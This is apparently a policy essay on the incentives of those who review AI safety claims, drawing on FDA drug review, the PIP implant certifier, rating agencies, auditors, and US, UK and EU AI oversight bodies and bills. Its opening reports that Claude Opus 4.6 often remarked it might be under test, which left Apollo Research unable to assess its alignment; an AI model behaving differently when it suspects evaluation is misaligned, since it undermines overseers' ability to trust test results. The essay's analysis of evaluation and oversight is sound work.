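Evaluators sometimes say how little they could conclude in the time available. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than two weeks after Apollo Research first received a version to test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. However, because the model often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo expected those to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment.

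Apollo seems to have behaved well. It would have been easier to report that it had found nothing alarming, which was true, and let readers take that as approval. Anthropic also published the explanation, although it didn't make the company look especially careful. But Anthropic still released the model, as one would expect when release is the default. The release may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had other evidence about the model's alignment, but the company went ahead without Apollo's opinion on this question.

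Reviewers' access can also be too narrow in scope. xAI's outside evaluators had an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, and they couldn't have learned what changed in the final version by testing that snapshot for more days. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had no launch deadline during their three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system, because it was already in use.

These examples can't show what is typical. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports contain little information about evaluators' access and resources. Readers therefore often can't tell whether an evaluator who reports no serious problems looked for two days or two months.

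Developers can delay or cancel their own launches, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. So a bad enough test result can outweigh a launch date, but only if someone has had time to run the test. It is much harder to argue for a delay because of a test that nobody has run yet.

### Has automation made short windows long enough?

OpenAI's 2025 reply was partly right. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and score the answers, and a company can run many such tests at once. If a set of tests that took ten days now takes one, a shorter window needn't mean less testing.

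Whether faster tests give reviewers more time to investigate depends on how much the company shortens the deadline. Suppose the head of testing used to have 14 days and the tests took ten, which left her four to investigate anything odd. If the tests now take one day and the deadline stays the same, she has 13 days to investigate. If the company cuts the total to five days, she has four again, and if it cuts the total to three, she has only two. In the last case, the company could truthfully say that it runs all the same tests as before, even though she has half as long to think about the results.

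Some work is also hard to speed up. For the comparison in the weapons example, the company would have to recruit people, train them and watch them work. Someone has to fix the problems the tests reveal and then retest the model. New models can also make old tests useless, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo couldn't have solved this by running its existing tests faster, because the problem was how to interpret them.

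Automated tests are best at finding problems that somebody has already thought of. Once a tester notices that rewording a question matters, a program can try 10,000 rewordings in an afternoon. AI systems can increasingly look for new problems too, which may eventually make a short window enough for most claims. Until then, a short window seems long enough to check that a new model is no worse than its predecessor on known dangers, but not to check a claim that it has no new ones.

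Companies could also start reviews earlier. A reviewer who has watched a model throughout its training needs much less time at the end than one who first sees it two weeks before launch. This is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators, who could do much of their work before anyone has set a launch date.

### Why have a deadline at all?

Before the 1992 law, the FDA took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug. Between 2012 and 2022 the median was 9.9 months, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra staff, but patients with serious illnesses got new treatments more than a year sooner. Even if the deadlines caused a few more withdrawals, they may have saved lives overall.

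*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay that argues strongly against regulatory delay, cites a 1973 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman found that the stricter drug law of 1962 had slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving their safety. The essay also notes that regulators normally tolerate only a 2.5% chance that a trial makes a useless drug look effective. Weighing both kinds of mistake would raise that limit to between 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, because patients who are about to die lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. This argument applies less well to AI models that might help someone make a weapon, because wrongly accepting such a model as safe endangers people who didn't choose to use it.

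Further testing eventually stops being worthwhile even for a very careful reviewer. Suppose the chance that a claim is false has fallen to 2%, and accepting it now would do 2 units of harm on average. Two more weeks of tests would harm society by about 0.75 units, so they are worthwhile if they would settle the question. Six more weeks would do about 2.3 units of harm, which is more than the tests could prevent on average.

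A reviewer with no deadline can also refuse by delaying. An official who fears blame for a disaster can ask for one more study, then another, and each request will sound reasonable. He never has to defend a refusal, and the developer has no decision to appeal. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA's critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained mainly that the agency approved drugs too slowly, not that it rejected them. A deadline forces the official to give an answer that other people can examine.

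Some of the people who wanted faster drug approvals came to regret them. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said that patients and regulators, with the best intentions, had together put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous evidence that they worked. Carpenter told reporters in 2008 that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a big increase in staff. More staff would shorten the queue without giving reviewers a reason to cut their reviews short, though a very cautious official could still use the added staff to request more studies.

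Most reviewers of AI models cannot currently block a release by delaying their review, because they have no power to stop it. The objection about delay applies mainly to internal reviewers whose approval a safety framework requires, and it would also apply to a regulator with the power to block launches.

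## Regulators and the certifiers they appoint

A regulator doesn't earn fees from the developer, and the developer can't dismiss him. But he may still have reasons to prefer one answer, most of which come from his agency's reputation, its ties to the industry or the law it works under.

*Reputation* matters because an agency needs politicians, experts and the public to trust it, so its officials fear failures that these people would notice. *Capture* means that an agency comes to share the interests or outlook of the industry it regulates. This can happen because officials hope to work for the companies, get most of their information from them, or answer to politicians whom the companies influence. A *mandate* is what an agency must by law promote or prevent.

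| Pressure | Pushes towards refusal when | Pushes towards acceptance when |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The public would trace a disaster to the agency's approval | Users, patients or companies complain loudly about delay |
| Capture | Established companies want strict rules that keep out smaller rivals | Officials depend on the companies for jobs, information or political support |
| Mandate | The law tells the agency to prevent harm | The law also tells it to promote the industry |

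Congress has changed the mandate of American nuclear regulators over complaints of both leniency and strictness. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics thought it was too easy on the industry, so Congress gave the licensing to a new agency that had no duty to promote nuclear power. Fifty years later, many people complained that this agency was too slow and strict, and Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

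### Is the FDA too cautious?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gave the best-known account of the FDA's caution in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*. He argued that much of the agency's power comes from its reputation. If doctors, scientists and Congress respect the FDA, companies will usually do what it asks without resisting. A drug that harms people after approval puts that respect at risk.

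The thalidomide disaster made this lesson hard for officials to forget. In 1960, a company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data, even though the company complained to her superiors. Thalidomide then turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, which she would not have received for delaying a harmless drug, and Congress gave the FDA more power.

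Carpenter also pointed out that approval is hard to undo, because an agency that withdraws a drug has to admit it made a mistake. An official who waits can still approve later. In his 2002 model, the agency waits until the complaints about delay outweigh what it expects to learn from waiting longer. His data on FDA reviews fitted the model fairly well. The FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthy patient organisations and a lot of press coverage, though such diseases may also differ in other ways.

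So concern for its reputation doesn't make the FDA equally cautious about everything. The overcautious official in the earlier example has a threshold of 0.5% because a false rejection costs him only 0.5 units. If pressure from a patient organisation raised that cost to 5, his threshold would be 4.8%, the same as society's. It would still be 0.5% for an equally good drug that treats a disease without such an organisation.

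In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict drug trials should be. Lowering the usual 2.5% limit on a useless drug's chance of passing also makes it harder for good drugs to pass, unless the company recruits more patients. The researchers counted as harm both the side effects patients suffer if a useless drug passes and the illness they go on suffering if a good one fails. They estimated the severity of each disease from American data on deaths and disability, then looked for the trial design with the least expected harm.

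In its case against regulatory delay, the essay *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* pointed out that for pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug was roughly ten times the usual one. But for prostate cancer, the best limit was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax. Most men with prostate cancer live for years, so a useless drug with bad side effects can do them a lot of harm compared with the disease.

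These limits describe how often useless drugs pass, not how many of the drugs that pass are useless, so they are not acceptance thresholds. Suppose half of all tested drugs work and a trial passes 95% of those. If the limit lets 25% of useless drugs pass, about 21% of the drugs that pass will be useless. This is a lot, but a dying patient with no other treatment might reasonably accept it.

The exact figures depend on some doubtful assumptions. The calculation treats a drug as equally likely to work or not before the trial, but an easier standard would encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. It also uses a single standard, while the FDA's varies. The agency has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which a useless drug would have only about a 0.06% chance of passing, but it often accepts less evidence for deadly cancers. The calculation is still a good reason to doubt that the FDA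 is simply too cautious. The same limit applied to very different diseases will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, although it protects officials, because it is hard to blame them for following the usual standard.

### How officials come to side with the industry

The best evidence on how job prospects affect reviewers comes from patent examiners. In 2018, Tabakovic and Wollmann reported that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have hoped to join. Friendship alone is hard to square with leniency toward firms that never hired them. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality.

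Hoping for an industry job can make officials stricter too. In 2015, deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who left for law firms that defend companies against it. On the whole, these lawyers had enforced the law more aggressively than their peers, perhaps because law firms want to hire people who have won difficult cases. A developer of AI models might prefer to hire an official who found serious problems in its tests, as long as the official hadn't stopped it from launching a model.

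Some capture could even improve an overcautious official's decisions. Suppose a job at an AI company would be worth 40 units to him, and refusing a claim would reduce his chance of getting it by five percentage points. He then loses another 2 units by refusing, which raises his threshold for refusing from 0.5% to 2.5%, closer to society's 4.8%. If refusing reduced his chance by 20 points, his threshold would be 8.5%, which is too lenient. The size of this effect doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so it can't be relied on to bring his threshold close to society's.

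Companies can also capture a regulator through information, without offering anyone a job. If only the developer understands its safeguards, officials will learn about them from its engineers and may come to see the risks as the engineers do. The regulator used Boeing's reviewers mainly because they knew more about the 737 MAX than the government staff who oversaw them.

### The certifier of PIP's breast implants

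Governments sometimes appoint private certifiers instead of doing the reviews themselves. In the European Union, manufacturers of risky medical devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national authority has approved to issue them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled most of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and discovered the fraud. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

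TÜV Rheinland's main task was to check PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that each implant matched the approved design. It also had to examine the design file and visit the factory periodically. European law at the time allowed unannounced visits but didn't generally require them. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that the law also didn't require the certifier to test implants or look through the company's purchase records unless there was evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors came.

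TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it, which is clearly true, so the case isn't direct evidence that a certifier knowingly passed a bad product to keep a client. But an unexpected visit might have found the gel, and comparing PIP's silicone purchases with its sales would probably have exposed the fraud. A notified body had little reason to do either, because the law required neither and the extra checks would have annoyed clients and raised its costs above its competitors'.

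There were about 80 notified bodies, and a certificate from any of them was valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer that found one too demanding could try another. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant whose design resembled one that had harmed patients, and they found a notified body willing to approve it. The investigation shows that a careless manufacturer could find a lenient certifier, but not how many did.

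The FDA had inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and sent it a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA was looking at a different product and didn't discover the industrial gel. Still, the FDA's inspectors didn't need PIP as a client, and the agency could keep the implants out of the country.

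In 2017, the EU replaced the old rules with a new regulation, which took full effect in 2021. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but the regulation changed a good deal else:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.
- For the riskiest devices, they must test important materials and, where appropriate, check that the amounts a manufacturer bought match the number of devices it made.
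- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and applications it withdrew.
- As a general rule, the same lead auditor can't audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

The check on materials might have caught PIP, and the disclosure rule makes opinion shopping harder. But too few notified bodies qualified in time under the stricter system, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to get new certificates because hospitals might otherwise have run short of safe devices.

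An AI auditor who checks only whether a company's controls work as intended has much the same task as TÜV Rheinland had. The nearest equivalent to checking the silicone would be confirming that the company released the same version of the model it tested, with the same safeguards.

Governments don't need to do every check themselves to avoid another PIP. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing systems in high-risk industries. It found that government bodies did more of the work when the information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. All four conditions apply to advanced AI. The paper recommends that public bodies directly carry out the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave many audits of company procedures to private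 firms under public supervision. It describes who does the work in each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. One of its examples of heavy government involvement is aviation, where Boeing's employees still did much of the certification.

### What government AI bodies can refuse

As of December 2026, none of the main government bodies that review advanced AI has a formal power to approve each model before release.

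| Body | Can it refuse? | What it needs from developers | Who might blame it, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Not before release, but the European Commission can later demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model | Reports and test results, which it can legally demand | The public, for not using its powers; companies and some governments, for slowing AI down |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Voluntary access to models and staff | Ministers and the public, for missing a danger; developers, for leaks or unfair findings |
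| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | Voluntary access to models | Congress, for missing a danger; the White House and companies, for getting in the way |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to being a regulator. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who sign that chapter must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a risk report for each of their most capable models.

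These powers solve part of the access problem, because a developer can't lawfully shut the AI Office out after an unfavourable finding. But the office still learns about most risks from reports that developers write. It would also have to act against a model already in use, which would bring more complaints than refusing one before its release. Its mandate is mixed, since it also helps to promote AI in Europe. If a model caused a disaster, people would ask why the office hadn't used its powers, but until then it is likely to hear mainly from people who think it asks for too much.

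The UK AI Security Institute has technical staff and government funding but no power to refuse a release. The British government has described it as a secondary check, with developers responsible for their own release decisions. The institute doesn't declare models safe, either, and this limited role protects it from some of the blame for a false acceptance. However, it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, so it has much the same problem as METR. It does have something valuable to offer them in return, because it can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The institute also belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 to explore such investment. An unwelcome report could therefore annoy the institute's own ministers.

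CAISI has the weakest position of the three. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave it a mandate that included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Congress hasn't established CAISI in law, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explained in June, so a future secretary could presumably reorganise it just as easily. If an official there upset an important company, the agency would have little legal protection.

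### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June created another way for the US government to examine models, but didn't mention CAISI by name. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave the agencies involved 60 days to develop a secret set of tests for this and a voluntary framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. That release may come some time before the public launch.

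The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval. That part covers only cyber capabilities, so a claim about biological weapons would fall outside it. The order also tells officials to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and to see that the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly. This mandate favours accepting safety claims, though it probably wouldn't protect an official who missed a serious cyber risk from blame. The NSA may have conflicting interests in a dangerous model, since it defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

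The companies had a chance to influence the order before Trump signed it. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May, after inviting leading AI executives. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order allows 30 days, which looks like a compromise much closer to the industry's number. But officials may have had good reasons to shorten a 90-day wait, so the change alone doesn't prove capture.

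The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House hasn't published it. Semafor reported that it would probably resemble the evaluations already under way, and that companies that hadn't been briefed might struggle to decide whether to join. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups with very different politics asked Trump to release it. They warned in their letter, ARI (2026), that a framework shared only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

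The one advantage of secrecy is that developers can't easily tune a model to pass tests they haven't seen. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but not the rules about who decides, what the agencies can ask for and what happens when they find a problem. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials have been lenient, overcautious or ignored.

They also can't tell how voluntary the process is in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The order gives the government no licensing power, but a company might hesitate to release a model if the government, which is also a customer, objects. If so, officials could block a launch informally without having to explain their decision or take the blame for it.

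The White House accord has a similar problem. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies probably know who is competent, but someone who got the job partly because the companies liked him may find it awkward to accuse one of them of breaking its promises.

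### Approval before release, or officials inside the company

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would give officials power over releases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

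Under MONITOR, an unfinished review would keep the model off the market, and an official would share the responsibility for every model he approved. The FDA is in a similar position, so MONITOR might lead to the same caution. But the FDA reviews drugs from hundreds of companies, while only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and their chief executives can speak to the president directly. If the official would lose 10 units by refusing a model, instead of 0.5, his threshold would be 9.1%, nearly twice society's. So a licensing law could make a regulator overcautious or lenient, depending on how well it protected officials from political pressure.

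MONITOR would also rely on *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that test developers against safety requirements, so the government would not do all the testing. If something went wrong with an approved model, the official who approved it could blame the private body only if its report had been good. Officials would therefore have a strong reason to follow the reports, and much of the decision would move to the private testers. If developers could choose among them, the system might have the same weaknesses as Europe's notified bodies. The July version of a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have required a yearly government report on whether such auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

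SAFE would avoid the private market for these tests. Its evaluators would have a legal right to be in the developer's building, so the developer couldn't punish them by withdrawing access. They could still make friends there or hope for a better-paid job at the company. SAFE would also need many evaluators; Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

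Under SAFE, the commerce secretary, not the evaluators, would have the power to block a release. A written warning from evaluators inside the company would make it much harder for the secretary to claim that nobody could have known about a danger, so the secretary could expect worse consequences for wrongly allowing a release. But if the evaluators found nothing, or softened their report, the secretary would have a good excuse for letting the model go ahead. The secretary also runs a department whose job is to promote American business. MONITOR would put its regulator in the same department, so both bills would recreate some of the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it that Congress removed from nuclear regulation in 1974.

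A few months earlier, Schiff had seemed to favour something closer to SAFE. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026). The two approaches would work reasonably well together, since inside evaluators could find problems early and a required approval would force somebody to respond to them.

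Companies are trying to shape the law too. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that he thought the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. SAFE's sponsors are also asking for comments on their text, though *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions experts, safety leaders and congressional committees rather than companies.

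According to Hashim and colleagues, most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, while the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Until then, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but might have no evaluators inside the company to identify it.

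## Liability for accepting a false claim

*Reviewer liability* is a reviewer's legal duty to compensate people who were harmed because she wrongly accepted a claim. An official who approves a dangerous model rarely has to compensate the people it harms, because American law protects most official judgements of this kind from lawsuits. Private reviewers have less protection.

A reviewer's liability depends on her own conduct, for example whether she checked the evidence carelessly or signed something she knew was false. The developer's liability is separate, and can arise even if no reviewer saw the model. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an AI developer in the United States is liable only if it failed to take well-established precautions, and the victim has to prove that those precautions would have prevented the harm.

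A reviewer can be held liable even if the regulator lets her keep her licence and clients ignore the scandal, because victims can sue her themselves. Damages can also grow with the harm, whereas losing a licence is the same penalty however great the harm.

Liability should make a lenient reviewer stricter. If the evaluator who wants to keep her client also expected to pay 90 units in damages for accepting a false claim, her threshold would fall from 33% to 4.8%, the same as society's.

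### When to make the reviewer pay

The best-known argument for suing reviewers comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. He used the term *gatekeeper liability* for cases where they could have disrupted the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who won't sign a company's books can make it very hard for it to sell shares.

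According to Huang's University of Chicago thesis, Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper are that she can detect and stop misconduct, can do so more cheaply than the state, and already has some incentive to do it. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) added that the gatekeeper's money and expertise relative to the wrongdoer's also matter. When the misconduct is deliberate, a lot depends on how easily the wrongdoer can avoid honest gatekeepers.

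Most of these conditions fail for an outside AI evaluator in the United States today. She can't reliably detect a false claim about a rare catastrophe, stop a release or keep the developer from replacing her. A small nonprofit could pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a major attack. The condition about cost seems more likely to hold, because evaluators already have expertise that a government would have to build.

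A law could fix some of this by requiring a certificate before release and making it harder to switch reviewers, but evaluators still couldn't detect dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

Even a well-placed gatekeeper may put more effort into avoiding blame than into preventing harm. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) examines a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels meant to address this. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion about a client to a regulator, and would then be immune from lawsuits over what they reported. They would have less reason to ignore signs of wrongdoing, and would have to speak up early, before they grew close to the client.

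It is hard to decide how much immunity to give gatekeepers who report suspicions. Broad immunity lets a gatekeeper report a vague suspicion and stop checking, but if the immunity is narrow, reporting could even increase her liability, because the report proves that she had noticed a warning sign. Tuch supported the proposal anyway. In one respect, it would suit AI evaluators better than ordinary gatekeeper liability would, because evaluators can report a doubt even when they can't stop a launch.

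Liability can also make gatekeepers too strict. Governments fine banks that fail to stop money laundering, and some banks have responded by leaving Caribbean countries, so honest customers there lose their accounts too. Huang points out that each bank gains by being slightly stricter than its competitors, because the launderers then go to the competitors. Heavy liability could similarly make reviewers compete to turn clients away, whereas opinion shopping makes them compete to be lenient. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) treats the basic trade-off as one between giving gatekeepers better incentives and possibly damaging the markets they serve.

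### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

For a long time, American credit rating agencies successfully argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Investors had to show that an agency had known a rating was false or had been reckless about its accuracy, so few lawsuits reached trial. In July 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act allowed them to show instead that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission to punish agencies.

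Liability could have made ratings more accurate by encouraging the rating agencies to investigate more carefully. But an agency might be sued for giving a good rating to a company that then defaulted, and was unlikely to be sued for giving a bad rating to one that survived. The agencies could therefore protect themselves by lowering all their ratings.

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested both possibilities on 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, excluding those of banks and other financial companies. After adjusting for each company's finances, they found that the odds of a "speculative" rating, the kind given to riskier bonds, were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a false warning, which they defined as a speculative rating for a bond that didn't default within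 a year, were 1.84 times as high.

Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the act to 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, though this change was only weakly significant. The bond market's reaction to upgrades stayed about the same.

The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition there and had more future business to protect. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high after the act as before it.

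These results show that the agencies became more cautious, but are weaker evidence that ratings got worse. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving a good rating, either before or after the act, so the study couldn't have detected a fall in false acceptances. The definition of a false warning is also harsh, because most speculative bonds don't default within a year even when the rating is sensible. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results when they allowed two years, but that only partly solves the problem.

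The recovery from the recession also complicates the result. Before any adjustment, false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%, so the increase depends on adjusting correctly for companies' improving finances. The researchers allowed for economic conditions in several ways and still found an increase. The weaker reaction to downgrades is probably their best evidence, because it doesn't depend on how they defined a false warning.

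*Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that the act's effect on how much investors learned from ratings depended on how complex the rated asset was. An average across all bonds may therefore hide improvements in some ratings.

The extra caution seems to have affected companies as well as investors. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated companies. The low-rated companies, which had the most to lose from another downgrade, borrowed and invested significantly less after the act.

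Another part of the act had a larger effect by making agencies liable as experts if their ratings appeared in the official documents for a new security. The agencies refused to let anyone include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those products. AI evaluators could react to liability in the same way, refusing to review claims about biological weapons while continuing to review claims about chatbot rudeness.

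### Auditors after the 1995 reform

Auditing in the United States provides evidence about the opposite change, a reduction in liability. Auditors must consider whether each client can stay in business for another year, and they add a *going-concern warning* to their report if there is substantial doubt. Failing to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt resembles a false acceptance, and warning about a company that survives resembles a false rejection.

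The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors, and limited many auditors' damages to their own share of the blame. Researchers then looked for a change in going-concern warnings:

| Study | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* | 383 that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998 | Auditors were less likely to have warned after the act |
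| Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* | 1,871 in financial trouble | Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000 |
| Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* | 694 in financial trouble that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001 | Warnings became less likely, especially from the six largest audit firms |

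All three studies adjusted for differences between the companies or looked only at companies already in trouble. But the act applied to the whole country at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. The late 1990s were also a boom, when an auditor might honestly have expected a struggling company to find new funding. The further fall in 1999–2000 could mean that auditors took years to realise how much the act protected them, or that something else was making them optimistic.

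The studies of bankrupt companies also can't show whether auditors became less accurate overall, because they leave out companies that survived. If auditors were giving many unnecessary warnings before 1995, fewer warnings might have been an improvement. Auditors weren't very good at predicting bankruptcy anyway. *There's No Place Like Home* notes that research repeatedly finds that auditors gave going-concern warnings before only about half of bankruptcies.

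*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* avoids the problem of timing by comparing parts of the United States that had different judges. Investors who sue do better in federal courts with more liberal judges, so auditors there face a greater legal risk. The paper measures this risk by the chance that a randomly chosen panel of three appeal judges would have a majority appointed by Democratic presidents.

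Its theory uses the same threshold as the AI examples and sets the auditor's loss from a missed bankruptcy equal to the chance of a lawsuit times the money at stake. Suppose an auditor would lose 5 units from an unnecessary warning and 100 from a successful lawsuit. If the chance of such a lawsuit rose from 5% to 15%, her threshold would fall from 50% to 25%. If it rose from 80% to 90%, her threshold would fall only from 5.9% to 5.3%. Extra liability therefore affects reviewers most when they previously faced little of it.

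The results fit this theory. The four largest audit firms, which are attractive targets for lawsuits everywhere, behaved much the same under liberal and conservative judges. Smaller firms gave significantly more warnings where judges were more liberal, and more of those warnings were false alarms. The rate of missed bankruptcies did not differ significantly between large and small firms under either liberal or conservative judges, so it is unclear whether the smaller firms' caution had any benefit.

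A warning can also protect the auditor directly. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013) describes a study of 147 financially troubled companies with major auditors, drawn from 1,211 companies involved in investor lawsuits. The study suggested that warning investors made a lawsuit against the auditor less likely. An auditor who feared lawsuits would then have a reason to warn investors even if she thought the company would probably survive.

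Together, the rating and auditing studies are good evidence that liability changes reviewers' verdicts, but they don't establish that it makes those verdicts more accurate.

### The patients who sued PIP's certifier

PIP went out of business soon after inspectors discovered the industrial gel in its breast implants. Many of the women with the implants therefore sued PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland. None of them had hired TÜV Rheinland, so the courts had to decide what it owed them.

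Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and asked the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a certifier's work is meant to protect patients, but that each country's law decides when a careless certifier must compensate them. The court also found that certifiers have no general duty to test implants or make surprise visits, so Schmitt needed evidence that TÜV Rheinland had ignored signs of trouble. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim in June 2017.

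In 2020, the same German court ruled more favourably for patients in a case brought by a health insurer, holding that certifiers could in principle be liable to them. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine what TÜV Rheinland had done.

In 2013, a court in Toulon, France, found the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered interim payments of €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court overturned the decision in 2015, France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018, and an appeal court in Paris found the company negligent in 2021. The amount due to each woman still depended on her own injuries.

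The Paris ruling came 11 years after the discovery of the fraud, and more than 20 after TÜV Rheinland began its inspections. A penalty this distant and uncertain is a weak deterrent. Suppose a certifier could cause 100 units of harm, but gives patients only a one in five chance of winning, and cares half as much about a payment due in 15 years as about one due now. It would treat the possible damages as a loss of only 10 units.

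### What an AI evaluator could owe

Outsiders can't tell how much most AI evaluators would have to pay for accepting a false claim. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public.

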